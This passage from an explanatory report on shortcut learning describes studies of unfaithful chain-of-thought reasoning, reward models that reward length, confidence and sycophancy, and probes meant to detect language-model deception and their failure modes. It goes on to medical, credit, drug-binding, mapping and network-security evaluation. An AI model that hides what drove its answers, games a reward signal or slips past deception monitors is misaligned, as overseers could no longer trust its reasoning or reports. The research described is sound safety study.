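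3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions that the hint influenced the answer.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 out of 1,000 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 60 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 30%. Some models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the evaluator should also repeat the questions without a hint. If 20 answers still switch to the one the hint suggested, then up to 20 of the 200 switches may not have been caused by the hint, and the reasoning in those cases would have had no influence to acknowledge.

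According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can use written reasoning to justify answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. Chen and colleagues studied the same question in newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several such experiments. One found that three reasoning models explained their answers substantially more faithfully than comparable models without reasoning training, but it used only one kind of hint, which tested whether a model goes along with the user. In another, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2%.

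That difference matters because a shortcut usually helps on the data an evaluator has. Rulers, for example, do predict cancer at the clinic that supplied the photographs. If models rarely mention the cues that lead them to correct answers, their explanations will be least informative about the shortcuts that raise test scores. But models may have failed to mention the helpful hint in some cases because they solved those puzzles without it.

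Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments each time. Reasoning models did better here too, but their explanations were still not entirely faithful.

Another method is to edit the model's written reasoning. Researchers cut it short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the part they changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* describes experiments of this kind by Lanham and colleagues, in which models could still reach the correct answer. Such a result can show that the written steps weren't necessary, but not what the model used instead.

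An evaluator can still use a model's explanation to decide what to test. If a model writes that it called a lesion cancerous partly because of a ruler, the evaluator can erase the ruler and ask again. An explanation that mentions only the lesion is much less informative. Asadi and colleagues found that their models' accounts of missing images looked no different from their accounts of real ones. The small language model that had never processed an X-ray wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

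## Reward models and probes that judge other models

Some learned models exist only to judge other models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that language model. A deception probe uses a language model's internal representations to estimate whether the model is being dishonest. Both learn which features to use from their training data, so both can rely on features that merely correlate with what they should measure. A reward model may favor length because longer answers are often better, and a deception probe may detect villain role-play because a model playing a villain often says false things.

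### How length comes to stand for quality

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which one people preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score R, and training fits the scores to the recorded choices through this formula:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The data show which answer won but not why, so the reward model can learn any signal that the winners tend to share.

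Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied answer length in three preference datasets. They trained language models against the resulting reward models, then grouped the answers by length into bands of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and compared the scores before and after training within each band. Only improvements within a band are gains that length doesn't explain.

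| Collection | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score with length | Gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | votes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | automatic generation | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but training against the reward model raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens, and nearly all the gain in reward came from the extra length. The reward models gave nearly equal scores to both answers in most of their training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. The reward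 model had apparently learned little besides length, although balancing also left it with less training data.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting language model beat the original one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Other language models judged these comparisons and may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

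A longer answer may be more informative, so length isn't always a spurious signal. To find out whether a reward model gives length too much weight, an evaluator has to vary it while keeping the content the same.

### Two answers that differ in style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about paradoxes to the wrong version raised the score to 4.66.

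The full benchmark contains correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. The reward model with the best overall score chose the correct answer 74.7% of the time when the styles matched. This rose to 89.0% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, and fell to 46.6% when the incorrect answer did. However, GPT-4o produced the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, so the concise answers also left out some content.

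Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that judges correctness should prefer either correct version to the wrong answer equally often. The oldest of the five, based on DeBERTa, was close to chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer ones chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

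A language model wrote the wordy versions and could have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise. To test whether the reward models were responding to length rather than to mistakes, Fein and colleagues erased the direction for wordiness from the models' representations. The gap between the concise and wordy versions shrank, while accuracy on the concise answers stayed about the same. If mistakes had caused the gap, the erased direction would partly have represented correctness, and accuracy should have fallen.

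They also compared plain answers with copies that began with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

The researchers tested for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, on questions that each reward model had ranked correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. Some of this may not be sycophancy. When the user suggested the right answer, the DeBERTa model preferred it only 60% of the time, although it had ranked that answer first without the suggestion. The extra text seems to have affected its scores regardless of what the user suggested. A user comment that suggests no answer would make a good control.

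Written principles don't necessarily prevent a bias toward sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model with readable weights to choices that the language model Gemma had made under a constitution that discourages sycophancy. Sycophancy still had a positive weight in the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) planted a shortcut by adding a sycophantic prefix to training data. A standard reward model then scored 11.4 points lower on test data from the same source and 5.8 points lower on other data.

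### How training amplifies a small bias

A reward model with a slight preference for length can produce a language model with a strong one. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution to this problem:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R/β)

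Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give the correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, which scores 4.48, and the longer wrong one, which scores 4.66. By the preference formula, the reward model predicts only a 54.5% chance that people prefer the longer answer. But with β = 0.04, the value that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer becomes exp(0.18/0.04), or about 90, times as likely as the correct one. The trained model would give it 99% of the time. Real training stops short of this solution, and reward models use different scales, but training still amplifies the small gap.

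Training also leads the language model to write answers unlike any used to test the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token, using four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths. With the strongest penalty, the average answer was 170 tokens long, down from 204 with no penalty, as they intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The researchers conclude that training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. That fits the reward models' tendency to score hedged answers lower, though the shorter answers themselves may account for part of the loss of accuracy.

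Scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether such a correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that succeeds and one that does harm can produce identical scores, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on which language model the developers train. They recommend training a language model against the corrected reward model, or using the reward model to select among the language model's answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough of this evidence to establish success.

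Correlations across different questions can mislead. Applying a published length correction to five reward models reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all questions. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. Training depends on the comparison within a question, because the language model controls only its answer.

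### What a deception probe learns

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025. They trained it on simple facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and it learned to use the model's representation to distinguish the two conditions. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation, but it sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

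Natarajan and colleagues trained probes in the same way. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then wrote identical statements into its replies. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't learn whether the statement was true. The model didn't generate the statements, and only the instruction differed. Such a probe could succeed by detecting that the conversation mentions deception, whether or not anyone is being deceived. In later work that Natarajan and colleagues cite, probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play.

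The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

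For each dataset, some other wording worked better, and picking the best one each time raised the average to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the wordings by their test results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721. The researchers conclude that deception takes several forms, each needing its own probe. Some wordings may instead happen to match a spurious signal in a particular dataset. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the honest and deceptive answers in those nine clearly differ in some way, but the difference might not be dishonesty.

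*Caught in the Act* (2025) checks whether a probe relies on correlated signals by repeatedly erasing the direction the probe finds and mapping which information affects its output. Researchers still have to determine what each direction represents.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the episodes containing a falsehood when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when set to flag 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the representation of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed a replay of their actions. The probe therefore can't have detected Gemini's intention directly and must have used signals in the recorded text, as a person reading the transcript would.

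### No biopsy for deception

These scores are also meaningful only if the labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

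The model may also be role-playing. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to send prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test on which the earlier probe did well has a similar problem, because it casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

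A prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake rather than a lie.

Wrong labels can make a worse probe score higher than a better one. Suppose 40 of 100 examples labelled "deceptive" are only role-play. A perfect detector of strategic deception would rank the other 60 above every honest example but couldn't distinguish the 40 from honest ones, so its measured AUROC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A probe that responded to any false statement, including those in role-play, could score 1.0.

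A dermatologist who doubts the label on a photograph can order a biopsy, which doesn't depend on how the lesion looked. If an image model disagrees with the biopsy, the model is probably wrong. Medical labels are often less reliable than a biopsy (software extracted those in ChestX-ray14 from radiologists' reports), but a hospital can usually pay for a better test. Researchers who study deception in language models have no comparable test. Smith and colleagues explain that we usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and in a plain conversation it takes no actions that could contradict its words.

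Researchers can use a model's written reasoning to label some clear cases of deception, such as when the model writes out a plan to mislead the user. But if they label only these cases as deceptive, every positive example contains talk of deceiving someone. A probe that recognised such talk would then score as well on the test as one that recognised deception.

### Labelling known falsehoods instead

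Smith and colleagues discuss a broader target that is easier to label, namely statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts around this target. In most of them, the conversation itself establishes the truth. For example, the model answers a question truthfully or falsely, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate.

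| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | honest |
| True | No | falsehood |
| False | Yes | falsehood |
| False | No | honest |

If the four cases are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label, so a probe has to combine the two. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they measured this against the judgement of another model, Claude Fable 5, which could make the same mistakes as the models that filtered the data.

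They then tested a probe on lies that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript. Two models with different hidden goals each denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that earlier probes had failed a similar test, so their failure didn't mean the information was missing from the representation.

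Here the label comes from knowing how each model was made, which is the nearest equivalent to a biopsy. The label is still only indirect evidence of what the model believes, because training a model on a fact doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which such training only sometimes implanted the belief.

The lying model had also encountered the goal in its own training, so the probe might have responded to a familiar goal instead of a lie. This is less likely because the probe learned mainly from ordinary conversations about other subjects. An evaluator could test this possibility by having the same model truthfully admit the goal, since the goal would be just as familiar in that case. If the probe detects falsehoods, it should flag the denial but not the admission.

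## What different fields accept as legitimate and as proof

Researchers who study deception in language models have no independent test to check their labels against, and no outside authority has ruled on which signals a probe may use. Most other fields have such a test, such a ruling, or both. A chemist can measure whether a drug binds to a protein. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but the law bars it from using some signals.

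| Field | Who decides what is legitimate | Can anyone manipulate the signal? | Is there an independent truth? | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | doctors and regulators | rarely on purpose, but changes in care can alter it | often, such as a biopsy | accuracy at other hospitals and in subgroups |
| Credit and hiring | legislators and courts | yes, applicants can | only for people who got the loan or the job | comparison of outcomes between groups |
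| Drug binding | chemists | no | yes, a laboratory measurement | accuracy on unfamiliar proteins and molecules |
| Forest mapping | ecologists, according to the map's purpose | no | yes, measurements on the ground | accuracy at sites that represent the mapped area |
| Network security | security analysts | yes, attackers will try | yes for staged attacks, less often for real traffic | no agreed standard |
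| Deception in language models | researchers | possibly, if training rewards a model for evading the probe | rarely | no agreed standard |

Manipulation matters because a signal can predict well in all the data collected so far and then stop predicting once people know a model uses it. If a lender's model favours people who apply in the morning, applicants who learn this can switch to applying in the morning without becoming any more likely to repay.

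### Medicine

Doctors judge whether a signal is a plausible sign of disease, and regulators decide what a manufacturer must show before selling a device. In draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives examples of confounding that include melanoma photographs containing a ruler and datasets in which the same instrument took every image of a diseased patient. The FDA also warns that such signals are hard to spot if the test data contain them too.

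It therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment (such as camera brand) and other relevant confounding factors.

These recommendations would probably expose a model that relied on rulers, either because a test site doesn't use them or because somebody listed them as a confounding factor. They are less likely to expose a pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains, because treated patients have drains at every hospital. Subgroup results may also be imprecise, because the FDA doesn't expect each subgroup to be large enough for a statistical test unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

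The FDA's recommendations on data and validation don't include a direct test of which signals a model uses, such as erasing the ruler. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the model's features and how they chose them, which is informative for a risk score with 20 predictors but not for a network that takes in pixels. It also warns that explanations shown to users can seriously mislead them if the visualisation is poorly designed, and asks manufacturers to validate any visualisations they include.

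For imaging devices that assist a doctor, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. A device might be useless because it relies on a shortcut, such as the presence of chest drains. A reader study can show that the device doesn't help, even if it doesn't identify the shortcut.

The FDA lists the guidance as a draft that is not for implementation. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not legal duties.

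The FDA has published only a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI. The paper proposes assessing them somewhat as trainee doctors are assessed, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The benchmarks would need careful design, since a small language model that never received an image outscored leading image models on questions about chest X-rays.

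Technical standards treat shortcuts as a risk to manage. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, describes AAMI CR34971, an FDA-recognised document on risk management for machine learning. Its list of risks includes confounding and proxy variables. A manufacturer who follows the document therefore has to consider them, but can do so by writing a paragraph about them or by running an experiment.

In *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) list the scanner, the slide's origin and the patient's age as possible confounders. They recommend collecting every case that meets the intended use over a period such as a year, from several international laboratories, and testing relevant subsets separately. They reject synthetic images in test sets because simplified models of real variation are likely to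 introduce their own biases. That is a good reason not to estimate a device's accuracy from edited slides, but an evaluator can still edit a slide to test whether a prediction depends on the stain.

### European law and the reporting guidelines

The EU AI Act classes many medical devices as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, given the place and setting where people will use the system. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

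The Act doesn't explicitly require a test at another hospital, although a developer would struggle to show that data from one hospital represent a whole continent. It also doesn't require an experiment to identify the signals a model uses. The closest requirement is that the technical documentation describe the system's general logic and the relevance of its parameters, which a strict assessor could treat as a reason to ask for such an experiment.

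None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, moving the date for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm COBALT. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the technical standards before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Those standards may be more specific about shortcuts than the Act is.

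Researchers have their own guidelines, such as TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024. This checklist has 27 items to report in a study of a clinical prediction model, including where and when the researchers collected the development and test data, how the two datasets differ, and how the model performed in key subgroups. A study with no external validation can still comply if the researchers report clearly what they did.

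Moons, Damen and colleagues published PROBAST+AI in 2025 for people who judge such studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. One question in the original PROBAST, from 2019, was whether every predictor would be available when doctors used the model. That question could reveal the drain problem in a chest X-ray model, since a patient arriving in the emergency department doesn't have a drain yet, but only if the reviewer realises that the drain is a predictor.

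None of these four documents requires a test of which signals a model uses. They rely mostly on measuring performance in enough places and groups, which is reasonable when a hospital mainly wants to know whether a device works for its patients. This approach protects less well against a signal that accompanies the disease everywhere, or one whose link to the outcome would change once doctors acted on the predictions, as asthma's would have in the pneumonia study.

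### Credit and hiring

In medicine, a signal that predicts the diagnosis at every hospital is usually welcome. In credit and hiring it may be illegal.

The US Supreme Court ruled on such a signal in 1978, in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*. The department had made female employees pay more into the pension fund because women live longer on average and so collect more. The court accepted that the generalisation was true but held that the practice was unlawful discrimination, because the law protects individuals and many women don't live longer than the average man. A Finnish tribunal reached a similar conclusion about credit in 2018. A lender had refused a man an online loan after scoring him on factors that included his sex, age, native language and place of residence, and the tribunal prohibited the practice.

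Deleting the protected trait from the data doesn't guarantee that a model ignores it, because other signals may correlate with that trait. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring model that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The model had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men.

An employer or lender who deliberately uses a proxy for a protected trait is discriminating just as if they had used the trait itself. US employment law can also prohibit a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The challenger can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less effect on the group. European law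 on indirect discrimination is broadly similar.

US federal agencies have pulled back from enforcing this rule about unintended effects. An April 2025 executive order made enforcement a low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the rule from its credit regulations. The rule remains in the employment statute.

### How auditors look for proxies

Most audits begin with outcomes. Suppose a hiring model selects 90 of 200 men (45%) and 60 of 200 women (30%). The impact ratio is

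30% / 45% ≈ 0.67

US agencies have used 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold since 1978, so this model would need a closer look. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish ratios like this one every year. The ratio can show that outcomes are unequal, but not which signal produced the difference.

Auditors can find the signal by checking whether an input still predicts the outcome within each group. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, half from group A and half from group B, and notices that those in the north of the city default more often.

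| | Borrowers | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, north | 100 | 10% |
| Group A, elsewhere | 400 | 10% |
| Group B, north | 400 | 20% |
| Group B, elsewhere | 100 | 20% |

Overall, 18% of borrowers in the north default, compared with 12% elsewhere, and the difference will persist as long as the two groups live where they do. But within each group, northern borrowers default at the same rate as borrowers elsewhere, so the address predicts default only because it is a proxy for group membership. This is the same test as stratifying BRAF predictions by MSI. If northern borrowers defaulted more often within both groups, the address would add some information beyond group membership, and the lender would have a better argument for using it.

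Auditors can then retrain the model without the address and measure how much accuracy it loses and how much the gap between the groups shrinks. If the accuracy hardly changes and the gap shrinks a lot, the lender has found a less discriminatory alternative. The gap may stay the same because the model reconstructs the address from other inputs, such as the shops where people use their cards.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a different remedy that also works as a test. The developer includes the protected trait during training, so that the weight on the address reflects only what it predicts within the groups, and then enters the average value of the trait for everyone when making predictions. In the example, the weight on the address would fall to zero. The lender must use the protected trait in training, however,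 which may itself be legally awkward.

A counterfactual test changes a trait such as race in an application and checks whether the decision changes. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers and assigned the names at random. CVs with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Auditors can give a hiring model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. But the address, school and club memberships stay the same within each pair, so a model that discriminates entirely through such proxies would pass.

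All these tests except the last require the auditor to know each person's group, but US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race outside mortgage lending. Auditors often use surname and neighbourhood as proxies for race. Errors in these estimates can distort the result, especially if people whose race is easy to guess differ financially from those whose race is hard to guess.

European privacy law has created a similar difficulty. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also postponed the Act's duties for systems used in employment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

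The data that lenders and employers use to measure accuracy is also incomplete and may be biased. A lender that has always refused people from the north has no record of how many would have repaid, and a manager's rating of an employee may reflect the same prejudice an auditor is trying to detect.

### Predicting which drugs bind

Chemists can legally use any predictive signal. A model that predicts whether a molecule binds to a protein is useful if it works for new molecules and new proteins, and chemists expect such a model to need information about both the molecule and the protein.

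Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance of deep learning in structure-based virtual screening*. DUD-E is a benchmark with 102 proteins. For each protein, it contains molecules known to bind and many more decoys, which researchers assumed wouldn't bind. The decoys resemble the binders in properties such as weight and charge, so a model can't succeed by picking out heavy molecules. But the benchmark's creators chose decoys with a different chemical structure from the binders, to make it unlikely that any would bind by accident.

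That precaution created a shortcut. Chen and colleagues trained some neural networks on the three-dimensional structure of the protein and molecule together, and others on the molecule alone. The molecule-only networks did about as well, although they had no information about the protein. They could learn which molecular structures were typical of binders and which of decoys. Known binders for one protein also tend to be variations on a few designs, so a network could often identify a binder by recognising its design.

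As with the language models trained on half of a sentence pair, this result shows that the benchmark is flawed, but not whether a network that receives the protein ignores it. A better benchmark would include each molecule twice, once with a protein it binds and once with a protein it doesn't. A model that received only the molecule would give both entries the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

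Overlap between training and test data can produce a similar illusion. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) examined models that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Developers usually train these models on the PDBbind collection and test them on the CASF benchmark. About half of the test cases had a close counterpart in the training data, with a similar protein and a similar molecule in a similar position. A program that simply averaged the binding strengths of the five most similar training cases was competitive with some published neural networks.

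When the researchers removed the overlapping cases and retrained two leading models, both did substantially worse on the benchmark. Their own model kept most of its performance, and it failed when they left out the protein, as a model that relies on the interaction should. A model that looks up similar cases may still be useful to a company that wants to make small changes to a known drug, but its benchmark score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar protein.

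### Mapping forests

Ecologists measure trees at sample sites and train models to predict forest biomass elsewhere from satellite images, climate and terrain. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues asked why published biomass maps disagreed so strongly when each had good test results. They trained a standard model on inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa.

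With randomly chosen test sites, the model explained more than half of the variation in biomass. The researchers then tested it on sites far from any training site. One way to do this is to remove every training site within a certain distance of a single test site, predict biomass at that site, and repeat with larger distances. Once the distance was large enough, the model explained almost none of the variation.

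Nearby forests tend to have similar biomass, rainfall and temperature. A model can therefore use the climate data to infer a site's rough location and predict the biomass of its neighbours, without learning how climate or the satellite signal relates to biomass. This worked on the randomly chosen test sites because they had neighbours in the training data.

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected to testing maps only at sites far from the training samples. If a map is meant to fill the gaps between sample sites, most mapped places have a sample nearby, so a test that removes all nearby samples makes the map look less accurate than it is. In their simulations of biomass mapping, testing at randomly chosen sites came closer to the true accuracy than testing at distant ones, although it was also unreliable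 when the samples were strongly clustered. They recommend testing the map against a new random sample collected from the whole mapped area.

Both groups can be right, because they are measuring different things. Ploton and colleagues showed that the model hadn't learned a relation it could apply to an unsampled region. Wadoux and colleagues asked how accurate the finished map is. Location is a legitimate signal for filling a gap between two measured forests, but a spurious one for predicting a forest 500 kilometres from the nearest measurement. Anyone using the map needs to know which of these two uses it was tested for.

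### Detecting attacks on networks

In network security, models classify internet traffic as harmless or as part of an attack. Attackers can learn from published research which signals these models use, so a signal they can change without spoiling the attack is a poor one, even if it has been reliable so far.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed a tool called Trustee that turns a trained classifier into a decision tree short enough to read:

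1. Run the classifier on recorded traffic and save its predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, ignoring the correct labels.
3. Find traffic on which the tree and the classifier disagree, add it to the tree's training data with the classifier's answers, and fit the tree again.
4. Repeat the process on different samples and keep the tree that agrees best with the others.
5. Cut away the branches that handle little traffic, and give the rest to someone who knows networks.

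The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs for which it gives the same answer as the classifier.

One classifier distinguished traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted connection, from ordinary traffic. Its decision tree depended on a few header values that differed because of how researchers had recorded the two kinds of traffic. Another classifier detected Heartbleed, an attack that exploits a software bug to read a server's memory. In the benchmark, the attacking computer had kept its connection open for unusually long, which distorted measurements the tree relied on. An attacker could close the connection each time, and the classifier did badly when the researchers generated Heartbleed attacks that did so.

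The new attacks are stronger evidence than the tree. If every attack in the recorded traffic has both a malicious message and a long connection, a tree that tests for either one will match the classifier's predictions equally well, so high fidelity can't show which one the classifier uses. Researchers can find out by generating traffic that has only one of the two. This is easier in security than in most fields, because researchers can stage as many attacks as they like in a laboratory and know for certain that each one is an attack.
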